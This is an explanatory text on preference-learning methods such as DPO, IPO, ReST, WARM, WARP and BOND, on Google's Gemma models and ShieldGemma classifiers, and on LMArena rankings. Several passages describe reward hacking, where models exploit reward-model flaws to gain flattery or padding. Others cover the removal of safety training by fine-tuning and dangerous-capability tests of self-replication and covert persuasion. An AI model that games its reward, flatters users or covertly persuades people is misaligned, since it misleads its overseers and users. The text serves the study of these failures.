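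The table compares three sources of preference pairs, each used with the same DPO loss and a 770-million-parameter model. The first two columns of figures show how often Google's PaLM 2 judged the response better than the target text in the fine-tuning data. For the last two, human raters saw all three responses and chose the best, with some ties.

| Source of pairs | PaLM 2, summaries | PaLM 2, dialogue | Raters' choice, summaries | Raters' choice, dialogue |
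|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| The model's own samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| Samples accepted by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

In PaLM 2's evaluations, most of the gain in dialogue came from using the model's own samples, and rejection sampling added little. Human raters' evaluations showed a clearer benefit from rejection sampling. In contrast to PaLM 2's evaluations, the raters also favoured DPO over plain sampling for summaries. RSO came first on every measure, but the size of its lead depended on both the judge and the model. With an 11-billion-parameter model, its lead over DPO shrank to one point on summaries but remained over 17 points in dialogue.

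Liu and colleagues also found signs of reward hacking with SLiC-HF's loss. On RSO's samples, it produced summaries that scored higher with the ranking model than those from DPO's loss (93.4% against 92.4%) but lower with PaLM 2 (69.3% against 71.9%). SLiC-HF's margin applies to the model's final probabilities, while DPO's loss measures the change from the starting model. When the team applied SLiC-HF's margin to this change instead, its score with PaLM 2 rose to 70.8%. The test was a little unfair to SLiC-HF because the researchers had left out its second term, which limits drift, though they had found that the term made no significant difference to their results.

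### IPO and near-certain preferences

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace another weakness of DPO to the formula that relates rewards to raters' choices. Under this formula, if 100% of raters prefer one response to another, its lead in reward must be infinite. The KL penalty cannot offset an infinite lead at any finite β, so the best tuned model never gives the other response.

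Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, three randomly chosen raters will all pick A about half the time. With one rater per pair, the observed preference is always 100% or 0%. This affects RLHF less in practice because a reward model never reaches infinite scores, and developers also limit its training. DPO loses this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

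*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as RLHF in which a response's reward is its average probability of being preferred to a response from the starting model. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model always has some effect.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. Against a random draw from the starting model, the first answer wins 75% of the time, counting a draw against itself as half a win, and the second wins 25%. The best share for the first answer then depends on β:

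| β | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 100% |

To train a model, IPO uses the squared loss

(tuned gap − starting gap − 1/(2β))²

where each gap is log P(preferred) − log P(rejected). For the pair of summaries in the SLiC-HF example, the starting gap is −0.5. With β at 0.5, IPO's target is a gap of exactly 0.5, and the loss grows if training overshoots it. SLiC-HF's loss has no such upper limit, and DPO's keeps falling as the gap widens.

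Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, they ran each method ten times on three comparisons, for 18,000 steps each time. DPO ended up always giving the winning response, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed near the starting probabilities when β was large. This confirms the argument about the penalty, but doesn't show that IPO makes a better chatbot.

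*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed target may be too small to correct a starting model that ranks a pair wrongly. If the starting gap were −3, IPO's target in the example would be −2. Training would end with a loss of zero even though the rejected summary was still about seven times as probable as the preferred one.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection, that IPO controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Both responses could become a hundred times less probable without changing the loss. SLiC-HF's second term helps prevent this by keeping up the probability of at least one good response.

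IPO's result also depends on which responses the raters compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's exact solution to study this effect. For example, 90% of people might prefer A to B, while 55% prefer C to B and 60% prefer C to A. If the data compares responses only with B, A has a reward of 0.90 and C has 0.55, so the model learns to give A. If it compares them only with A, C has 0.60 and A has 0.50, so the model learns to give C, even though people's preferences are the same.

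### ReST's cycle of sampling and filtering

Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, introduced, needs no pairs. It alternates between two steps:

- Grow: the model writes many responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
- Improve: the program removes every response below a threshold and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It then repeats this on the same responses with a higher threshold, for example 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9.

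Generating responses takes the most computation, so using them several times reduces the total. Developers can also read the filtered responses before training and may notice if the reward model favours something odd.

The researchers tested ReST on machine translation, using an existing model of translation quality as the reward. The table gives results for German to English.

| Training | Average reward | Samples, millions |
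|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.9 | 16 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 |

Filtering the same samples more and more strictly added almost six points. PPO barely improved the reward and lowered the translations' BLEU score by nearly 8 points, while ReST's BLEU score didn't change.

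Human raters preferred every version of ReST to supervised fine-tuning, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. Their scores were highest after one Grow step, although a second Grow step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations differ more from those it was trained on. They suggest collecting new human ratings between rounds, as DeepMind did for Sparrow.

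ReST also learns nothing from the responses it removes. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Reddit summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge, it won only 34% of the time, half of DPO's rate. They ran a single round with one threshold, so the result doesn't show ReST at its best. Still, Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared fine-tuning on the best samples with SLiC-HF, which also uses the worse ones.

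Filtering works better where a program can check the answer. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a version of ReST to mathematics and programming and reported large gains without losses on other tasks. But a model may still achieve less in one attempt than it could in many. *ReST-RL* (2025) filters solutions, has the model complete the beginnings of the selected ones in new ways, and then applies reinforcement learning to the new parts. On several programming benchmarks, this did better than the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with.

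### Averaging weights in WARM and WARP

ReST's second Grow step raised the reward but not the human ratings, so a better training loop isn't enough if the reward model is unreliable. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons reward models are unreliable: the dialogue model's responses become unlike those the reward model learned from as training proceeds, and human preferences are inconsistent.

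The remedy, called weight averaged reward models (WARM), is to fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights (parameters). To see why this can help, suppose a very simple reward model scores a summary by multiplying the summary's accuracy by one number and its length by another, then adding the results.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
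| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A summariser that trains against Model 1 can raise its score by adding words. Padding gains it very little if it trains against the average of the three models, because their errors about length mostly cancel out. The average still rewards accuracy because all three models do.

*WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that the networks on a straight line between them, including the average, also work well. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. An ensemble runs every reward model and averages the scores, whereas WARM runs only the averaged network, so scoring a response takes no more computation than with a single reward model.

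Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarisation experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. However, averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share. If raters favour long summaries, every model in the table will have a higher weight on length, and so will the average. In Search Engine Journal, Montti quotes the paper's warning that WARM doesn't completely remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

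Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, average the dialogue models instead. Weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP) takes its name from "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training. It aims to raise the reward further than the KL penalty usually allows, without losing what the model learned in pretraining. *WARP* merges weights at three stages:

1. During each training run, the KL penalty measures distance from a moving average of the model's own recent weights. The model can therefore move further than if the penalty tied it to a fixed starting point.
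2. The developers merge several models from separate runs.
3. They move the merged model part of the way back towards the starting model, to recover abilities that training may have weakened.

The result can serve as the starting model for another round.

Merging policies limits reward hacking for much the same reason that merging reward models does. One training run may teach a model to flatter because flattery raises its score, and another may teach it to write long lists. Merging the two models should weaken each habit more than the skills that both runs improved. But if the same reward model overrates flattery in every run, all the policies may learn it, and merging won't remove it. The extra runs also multiply the computation needed for training, though the final chatbot is a single network and needs no more computation to use.

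### BOND and the best of n in one sample

Reranking worked well for GopherCite but requires extra computation for every reply. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025), short for best-of-n distillation, trains a model to produce in a single attempt the responses that reranking would have picked.

To do this, they need to know how reranking changes the probability of each response. Take any response and let F be the probability that a random sample from the starting model scores no higher. The best of n samples scores no higher only if all n of them do, which has probability Fⁿ. If no two responses have the same score and each one is individually improbable, it follows that

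best-of-n probability = starting probability × n × Fⁿ⁻¹

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor n × Fⁿ⁻¹ over the responses that reranking picks. This equals log n + (n − 1) × (average of log F). The average of log F for the best of n samples is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the highest-scoring response | 4 | 16 |
| Factor for a response at the 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 |
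| Factor for the median response | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Average percentile of the chosen response | 80th | 94th |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.64 | 1.84 |

Going from 4 samples to 16 almost triples the divergence but raises the average response only from the 80th percentile to the 94th.

The formula overstates the divergence when many samples are identical. In the earlier example of Nadal's age, the starting model gave a plain answer 90% of the time and a higher-scoring answer with a source 10% of the time. The best of four samples would include a source 34% of the time, and the KL divergence would be only 0.22.

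BOND trains the model to match the distribution of responses that best-of-n reranking would pick. Sessa and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted sum of the KL divergence in both directions. One direction is large if the model neglects responses that reranking would often pick, but using it alone could leave the model with too many mediocre responses. The other is large if the model gives responses that reranking would almost never pick, but using it alone could leave the model with too little variety.

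A large n makes the target hard to learn, because very few samples from the starting model resemble it. BOND therefore moves towards it in stages. The model learns to match the best of a few samples from a reference copy, the "anchor", and the anchor then moves towards the improved model. If a model has learned to match the best of 4, each new response is equivalent to the best of 4 old ones, so the best of 4 new responses is equivalent to the best of 16 old ones.

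BOND's target depends only on the order of the rewards. If the reward model mistakenly gives a response a score of 1,000, BOND treats it like any other top response, whereas in ordinary RLHF the factor e^(reward/β) would give it nearly all the probability. This limits the damage from extreme scores, much as IPO's bounded reward does. But if the reward model ranks a bad response first, BOND still trains the language model to give it.

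The researchers tested BOND on summarisation and on Gemma models, where *BOND* (2024) reports better results than other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, object that BOND's repeated stages are "prohibitively expensive in practice" because they need so many samples and so much computation. This matters less if many people will use the model. Best-of-16 reranking takes 16 times the work to write every answer, so by avoiding it, a chatbot with millions of users could quickly save more computation than BOND's training used, while a research prototype might never do so.

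## Gemma, Google's open models

Gemma is a family of models, smaller than Gemini, that Google began releasing in February 2024. Google publishes Gemma's parameters, or weights, which it doesn't do for Gemini, so anyone can download a Gemma model, run it on their own computer and train it further. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads.

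Google has also described Gemma's post-training more openly than Gemini's. It based Gemma on the research behind Gemini and says it has designed the two families together since Gemma 3. The Gemma reports are therefore the best public guide to Google's recent methods, although they don't prove that Gemini was trained the same way.

### Four generations

The first report is *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024). The table also draws on *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026).

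| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | February 2024 | June 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
| Parameters, billions | 2 and 7 | 2, 9 and 27 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 | 2.3 to 31 |
| Pretraining tokens, trillions | 3 and 6 | 2, 8 and 13 | 2, 4, 12 and 14 | Not published |
| Distillation in pretraining | None reported | The 2 and 9 billion models | All models | Not stated |
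| Examples for fine-tuning | Written by people and models | Responses mostly by a larger model | Distillation from a large tuned model | "Similar" to Gemma 3 |
| Reward signals | Human preferences | Human preferences | Human preferences, code execution, correct maths answers | Not stated |
| Preference methods named | None | None, but the team averaged several models | BOND, WARM and WARP | None |

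For Gemma 1, Google used SFT and then RLHF with a reward model trained on pairs of responses, much as for Gemini 1.0. To help choose the training data, the developers had a larger language model compare responses from the model under test with those from a baseline, in random order, and pick the better one. They used the same judge during RLHF to guard against reward hacking. If the reward rises but a separate judge doesn't rate the new responses as better, the model is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

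Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times larger than the model it trained, and Google designed it to give more weight to long conversations. Raters held conversations based on 500 scenarios, averaging 8.4 user turns, and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The previous 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.32, while Gemma 2 scored 3.64 with 2 billion parameters and 4.20 with 27 billion.

All four reports recommend including examples of hedging, refusals and faithful use of a source. The developers found that these examples made the models more factual without lowering other scores, but the reports give no figures.

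Gemma 4 added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In June, Lacombe and Martins (2026) introduced a 12-billion-parameter version in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. The Gemma 4 technical report describes the architecture at length but covers the training method in only a few sentences, so Gemma 3 is the most recent generation for which Google has named the rewards and training methods.

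### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. *Gemma 2* justifies using it by pointing to the small gains from longer training, which had been the main way developers improved small models. The latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to gain a percentage point or two.

In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies a single correct token at each position. Suppose it reads "Rafael Nadal plays tennis". Training makes "tennis" more probable after "plays" and everything else less probable, even though "left-handed" would also have been a good continuation. A teacher can supply this missing information:

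1. The program gives the same text to the teacher and the student.
2. At each position, the teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, which for Gemma 3 has 262,000 entries.
3. For Gemma 3, the program samples 256 of these tokens according to the teacher's probabilities. It sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. An algorithm adjusts the student to reduce the loss, which is −Σ P(teacher) × log P(student), summed over the tokens.

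In this invented example, each word is one token.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "tennis" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "left-handed" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "for" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The student's loss is 1.04. It reaches its minimum, 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With ordinary training on the word "tennis", the loss would start at 0.69 and fall to zero only if the student gave "tennis" a probability of 100%.

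To measure the benefit of distillation, the Gemma 2 team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without it. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after ordinary training and 67.7 after distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In another experiment, a distilled model with 400 million parameters had a perplexity of 17, the same as an ordinary model with 1 billion. These comparisons use the same amount of text for both methods, but distillation takes more computation because it also has to run the teacher. The extra computation is easier to justify for a model that millions of people will run on their own devices.

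The Gemma 3 team compared two teacher models and found that the smaller one gave better results after a short training run, while the larger one gave better results after a long run. Earlier studies had often recommended small teachers, and the team suspects that those studies used training runs too short to show the advantage of a better teacher.

Google also used distillation in post-training. For Gemma 2, a larger teacher model wrote most of the example responses. The student model then wrote its own responses, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token in them. This trained the student on situations that might never appear in the teacher's responses. For instance, a student that tends to start a calculation with the wrong step needs to learn what to write next.

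Training a student model on a teacher model's responses saves a lot of work, but people then shape those examples mainly through the teacher's earlier training, and the student may copy the teacher's mistakes. Gemma's developers filtered out toxic responses and those in which a model misidentified itself. Both are easier to detect than a plausible factual error.

### Rewards that a program can check

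Gemma 3's reinforcement learning combined three kinds of reward. The team trained reward models on human feedback and averaged them using WARM to score qualities such as helpfulness. For code, the reward came from running the program, and for mathematics, from comparing the model's answer with the known solution.

If a user asks for a function that reverses a word, a program can call the function with "tennis" and check that it returns "sinnet". A confident explanation or neat layout might impress a human rater but doesn't affect this check. However, rewarding the correct answer may also reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. And no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so human preferences are still necessary for much of what a chatbot does.

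The scores below are percentages for the post-trained models. HiddenMath is another mathematics test, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 75.6 | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | 14.8 | 43.0 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.4 | 12.6 | 29.7 |
| FACTS Grounding (faithfulness to a document) | 62.4 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
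| SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls the 4-billion-parameter model competitive with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The small model does match it in mathematics and in using documents, but it is clearly worse at programming and recalling facts. Even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores less than one point higher than Gemma 2 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. This fits LaMDA's results, where knowledge of facts depended heavily on model size.

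The improvement in mathematics suggests that checkable rewards work well. But the table can't show how much they contributed, because Google also changed the pretraining data and the distillation, and published no version of Gemma 3 trained without these rewards.

### Tools released with the models

A company that runs its own chatbot can filter what users write and what the model answers, but developers who download Gemma have to build these filters themselves. To help them, Google launched the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with the first Gemma models. It contains guidance and software for designing and testing safer applications.

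*ShieldGemma* (2024) introduced classifiers, based on Gemma 2, that estimate whether a user's message or a model's response contains sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment or hate speech. Developers can use them to check each message before it reaches the chatbot and each reply before it reaches the user.

The ShieldGemma team measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AU-PRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. If 10 of 100 texts are harmful and the classifier flags 12, including 9 of the harmful ones, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The AU-PRC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

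The team reports that ShieldGemma's AU-PRC (area under the precision-recall curve) on public benchmarks is 10.8% higher than that of Llama Guard, a similar classifier from Meta, and 4.3% higher than that of WildGuard. The training data was mainly synthetic. A developer who wants to use ShieldGemma still has to choose a threshold and test it on real messages, because AU-PRC averages over thresholds and doesn't measure how many harmless messages a particular one will block.

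*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extended the approach to images. Its 4-billion-parameter classifier, built on Gemma 3, labels dangerous, sexually explicit and violent images.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 to help researchers study what happens inside the Gemma 3 models. It includes sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into a small number of active "features". Researchers try to work out what a feature represents by looking for the texts that activate it. If Gemma refused to answer a harmless question about killing a computer process, they could check whether a feature related to violence was active.

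### Safety training that users can remove

Google trains Gemma to refuse harmful requests, but this training exists only in the weights, which users can change. Fine-tuning the model on examples that comply with such requests can undo it. Google's original terms of use prohibited harmful applications, but Mesnard and colleagues admit that they "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent".

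A malicious user may not need to do this, because Google also releases the pretrained versions, which have had no safety post-training. Their main protection is that Google filtered some harmful text out of the pretraining data.

Google can't recall a Gemma model after releasing it. It can correct a fault in the next version, but people can keep using the old one. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, the smallest models in that generation run offline on phones, where Google can't filter conversations. The Gemma 3 team had received no reports of malicious use, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because misuse can happen on a private computer.

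Since refusals are removable, tests of what a model is able to do matter more than they would for a hosted chatbot. The Gemma 2 team ran several on the 27-billion-parameter model:

- In simulated hacking, it solved 34 of 76 challenges in an easier set, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It solved 1 of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 in another.
- It completed none of ten tasks related to copying itself to other machines and acquiring resources, though it passed 22 of 45 intermediate steps.
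- In conversations where it had secret instructions to persuade people to click a suspicious link, 34% of participants clicked. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 36%.

These results are for the model as Google trained it. A determined user might achieve more by fine-tuning it specifically for hacking.

Google tested Gemma 3 less extensively for dangerous abilities, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model usually give enough assurance about a weaker one. It did test the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and found it low. For Gemma 4, the team reports "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters, but publishes no rates.

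The first of Google's two arguments for releasing Gemma is that open models have benefits a hosted service can't provide. Small companies can adapt them cheaply, and safety researchers can examine the weights and compare a model before and after post-training. For example, outside researchers couldn't use Gemma Scope 2 on a model whose weights were secret.

The second part is that Gemma adds little risk. The reports on the first three generations argue that its effect would be "negligible" because larger and more powerful models were already available. This argument is reasonable for any one release, but every developer with a slightly weaker model can say the same, and together their releases may make misuse easier. It also depends on Gemma remaining less powerful than competing models. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* drops the argument and says instead that Google releases models only when it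 is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

With Gemma 4, Google also dropped its contractual restrictions and adopted the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit what people may use the software for. Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use* quotes Farabet and Lacombe, who wrote that Google had listened to feedback and believed in "empowering the developer ecosystem without restrictive barriers". The old terms probably stopped few criminals, but they gave Google a legal basis for acting against a company that openly misused Gemma.

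### The withdrawal from AI Studio

Gemma's best-known failure was its answer to an ordinary question, without any fine-tuning. At the end of October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Pichai that Gemma had defamed her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model invented an accusation and set it during a 1987 state senate campaign. Nobody had made such an accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Blackburn added that the links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles.

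Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said that people who weren't developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product. Developers could still use the models through Google's programming interface, and downloaded copies still worked.

Gemma was a poor choice for such questions. The largest Gemma 3 model answered 10% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a small model is likely to get details like a politician's early career wrong. But Google had trained Gemma 3 for conversation and presented its chat abilities as a main improvement, so the company should have expected people to ask it about the world. Google had also trained the model to hedge, and the safe answer to the question about Blackburn would have been that it knew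 of no such accusation.

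## Gemini on the LMArena ranking

LMArena is a public website that ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. Most raters of Google's earlier chatbots were paid and followed written instructions. LMArena's visitors ask whatever they like and follow no guidelines, so their votes give an outside view of whether people like Gemini's answers. A high rank is also good publicity, which gives developers a reason to train their models to win votes.

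### From votes to scores

A visitor to LMArena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

LMArena gives each model a strength instead of using a plain win rate, which would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. It predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths, using the formula that Sparrow's developers applied to reward scores. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, and the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)).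 A lead of 50 points therefore gives a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 57%.

| Lead in points | Expected wins in 100 votes, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

One person would hardly notice a 50-point difference in rating, because the weaker model still wins 43 times in 100. Measuring it takes many votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating still has a margin of error of about 20 points.

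### Experimental models in first place

In August 2024 Google had two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro on the site, named only by their dates, 0801 and 0827. Both ranked second in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), behind a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 14 November 2024, Gemini-Exp-1114 reached joint first place with GPT-4o after more than 6,000 votes. It scored 1344, against 1301 for the previous Gemini model, according to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*. OpenAI took the lead with a new version of GPT-4o dated 20 November. A day later Google released Gemini-Exp-1121, which gained another 20 points and tied for first, according to an LMArena post quoted by TestingCatalog.

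Google said little about what these models were. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* couldn't establish whether Exp-1114 was an early Gemini 2. Anyone could try it in AI Studio, but many LMArena visitors had probably voted on it before Google released it. LMArena's announcement, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Google drops new Gemini model and it goes straight to the top*, said that visitors had been testing it "over the past week".

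### Publishing the best of ten

LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distorts the ranking. Many of the researchers were at Cohere, an AI company that competes with Google on the site. From January to March 2025, the team collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Nearly all of Google's were Gemini models. The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker.

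A developer can test ten variants and release only the one that scores best, which is reranking applied to whole models instead of replies. Suppose the ten variants are identical, with a true score of 1300, and each receives 1,000 votes. The margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The chance that none of the ten scores above 1300 is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1315.

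In practice the variants differ. The second column of figures assumes that their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard deviation of the measured scores is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.

| | Ten identical models | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| Average published score | 1315 | 1322 |
| Average true score of the published model | 1300 | 1311 |
| Overstatement | 15 | 11 |

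New votes after the release would gradually remove the overstatement, but not the 11 points the developer gained by finding a variant that voters really prefer.

Singh and colleagues' own estimates are larger but inconsistent. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

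Cohere also tried the method on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who can hide the lower score still gains four places by luck.

LMArena also pointed out that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. It promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, a threshold Google's ten variants would not have exceeded. By September 2025 the site had dropped the threshold. Under the policy in LMArena (2025), the score of any model tested before its release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

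### Who receives the data, and what it is worth

Each battle also gives the developer a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small developer.

LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever made them. It also objected that the paper credited open models with only 8.8% of the data, when the real figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

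To measure how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three data mixtures of equal size. They then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
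| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but didn't improve the MMLU score. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result isn't evidence about the live ranking. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with that ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment shows that arena data helps with arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points a developer would gain with human voters.

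Some prompts on the live site also recur from month to month. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large share of one month's prompts can therefore anticipate some of the next month's.

### What voters reward

The Decoder reported that LMArena defended testing before release, saying that if it helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on which qualities people prefer in a response.

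One of them is for long answers. LMSYS measured this with style control, which adds the style of the two answers to the formula for the vote. For length, the added term is a coefficient multiplied by a normalised version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length between two answers, divided by their combined length, is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The program estimates a coefficient for this measure together with the models' strengths, so a model no longer gets credit for winning through length alone. The method treats headings, bold text and lists the same way.

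Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and lists had the next largest, 0.031. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of 43 points. With style control, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Google's two experimental Pro models stayed in 2nd place, but an experimental version of its smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 6th to 9th. In November, Exp-1114 dropped from joint 1st to 4th with style control, according to The Decoder.

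Voters also like enthusiasm. In a later analysis, Arena had a Gemini model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, perhaps because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. Refusals may lose votes too. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too often.

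Style control can't separate padding from useful detail. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be correct, so the correction may take away credit the model deserves. It also can't detect false claims or flattery. A visitor who believes a wrong answer will vote for it, whatever its length. GopherCite's developers had tried to avoid this problem by showing raters the evidence.

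### Evidence that Google tuned for the ranking

In the *Gemma 2* report, Google acknowledges training the models on prompts, but not answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations that LMSYS gathered partly through Chatbot Arena. A model can learn from these prompts what visitors ask, but not which answers they prefer. Google also had access to newer data, because LMArena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models".

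The claim that Google chose Gemini versions by their arena scores is an inference. Singh and colleagues argue that no developer could build two leading models within a week, as Google appeared to do in November 2024, unless it was testing several at once. This is plausible, and the ten private variants in early 2025 support it. But developers can also test variants to find faults, and Google has not explained how it chose. There is no public evidence that Google trained Gemini on the votes.

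If Google did tune for votes, it changed more than the formatting. Exp-1121 ranked second with style control, while Exp-1114 had by then fallen to fifth, according to the post that TestingCatalog quoted. Google's models also did well in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking based on human votes. Gemini 3 Flash shared first place in a version of its table that includes OpenAI's models from December 2025. This makes it less likely that Google's success depended on features of one website, though both rankings measure what people like.

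### The ranking in late 2026

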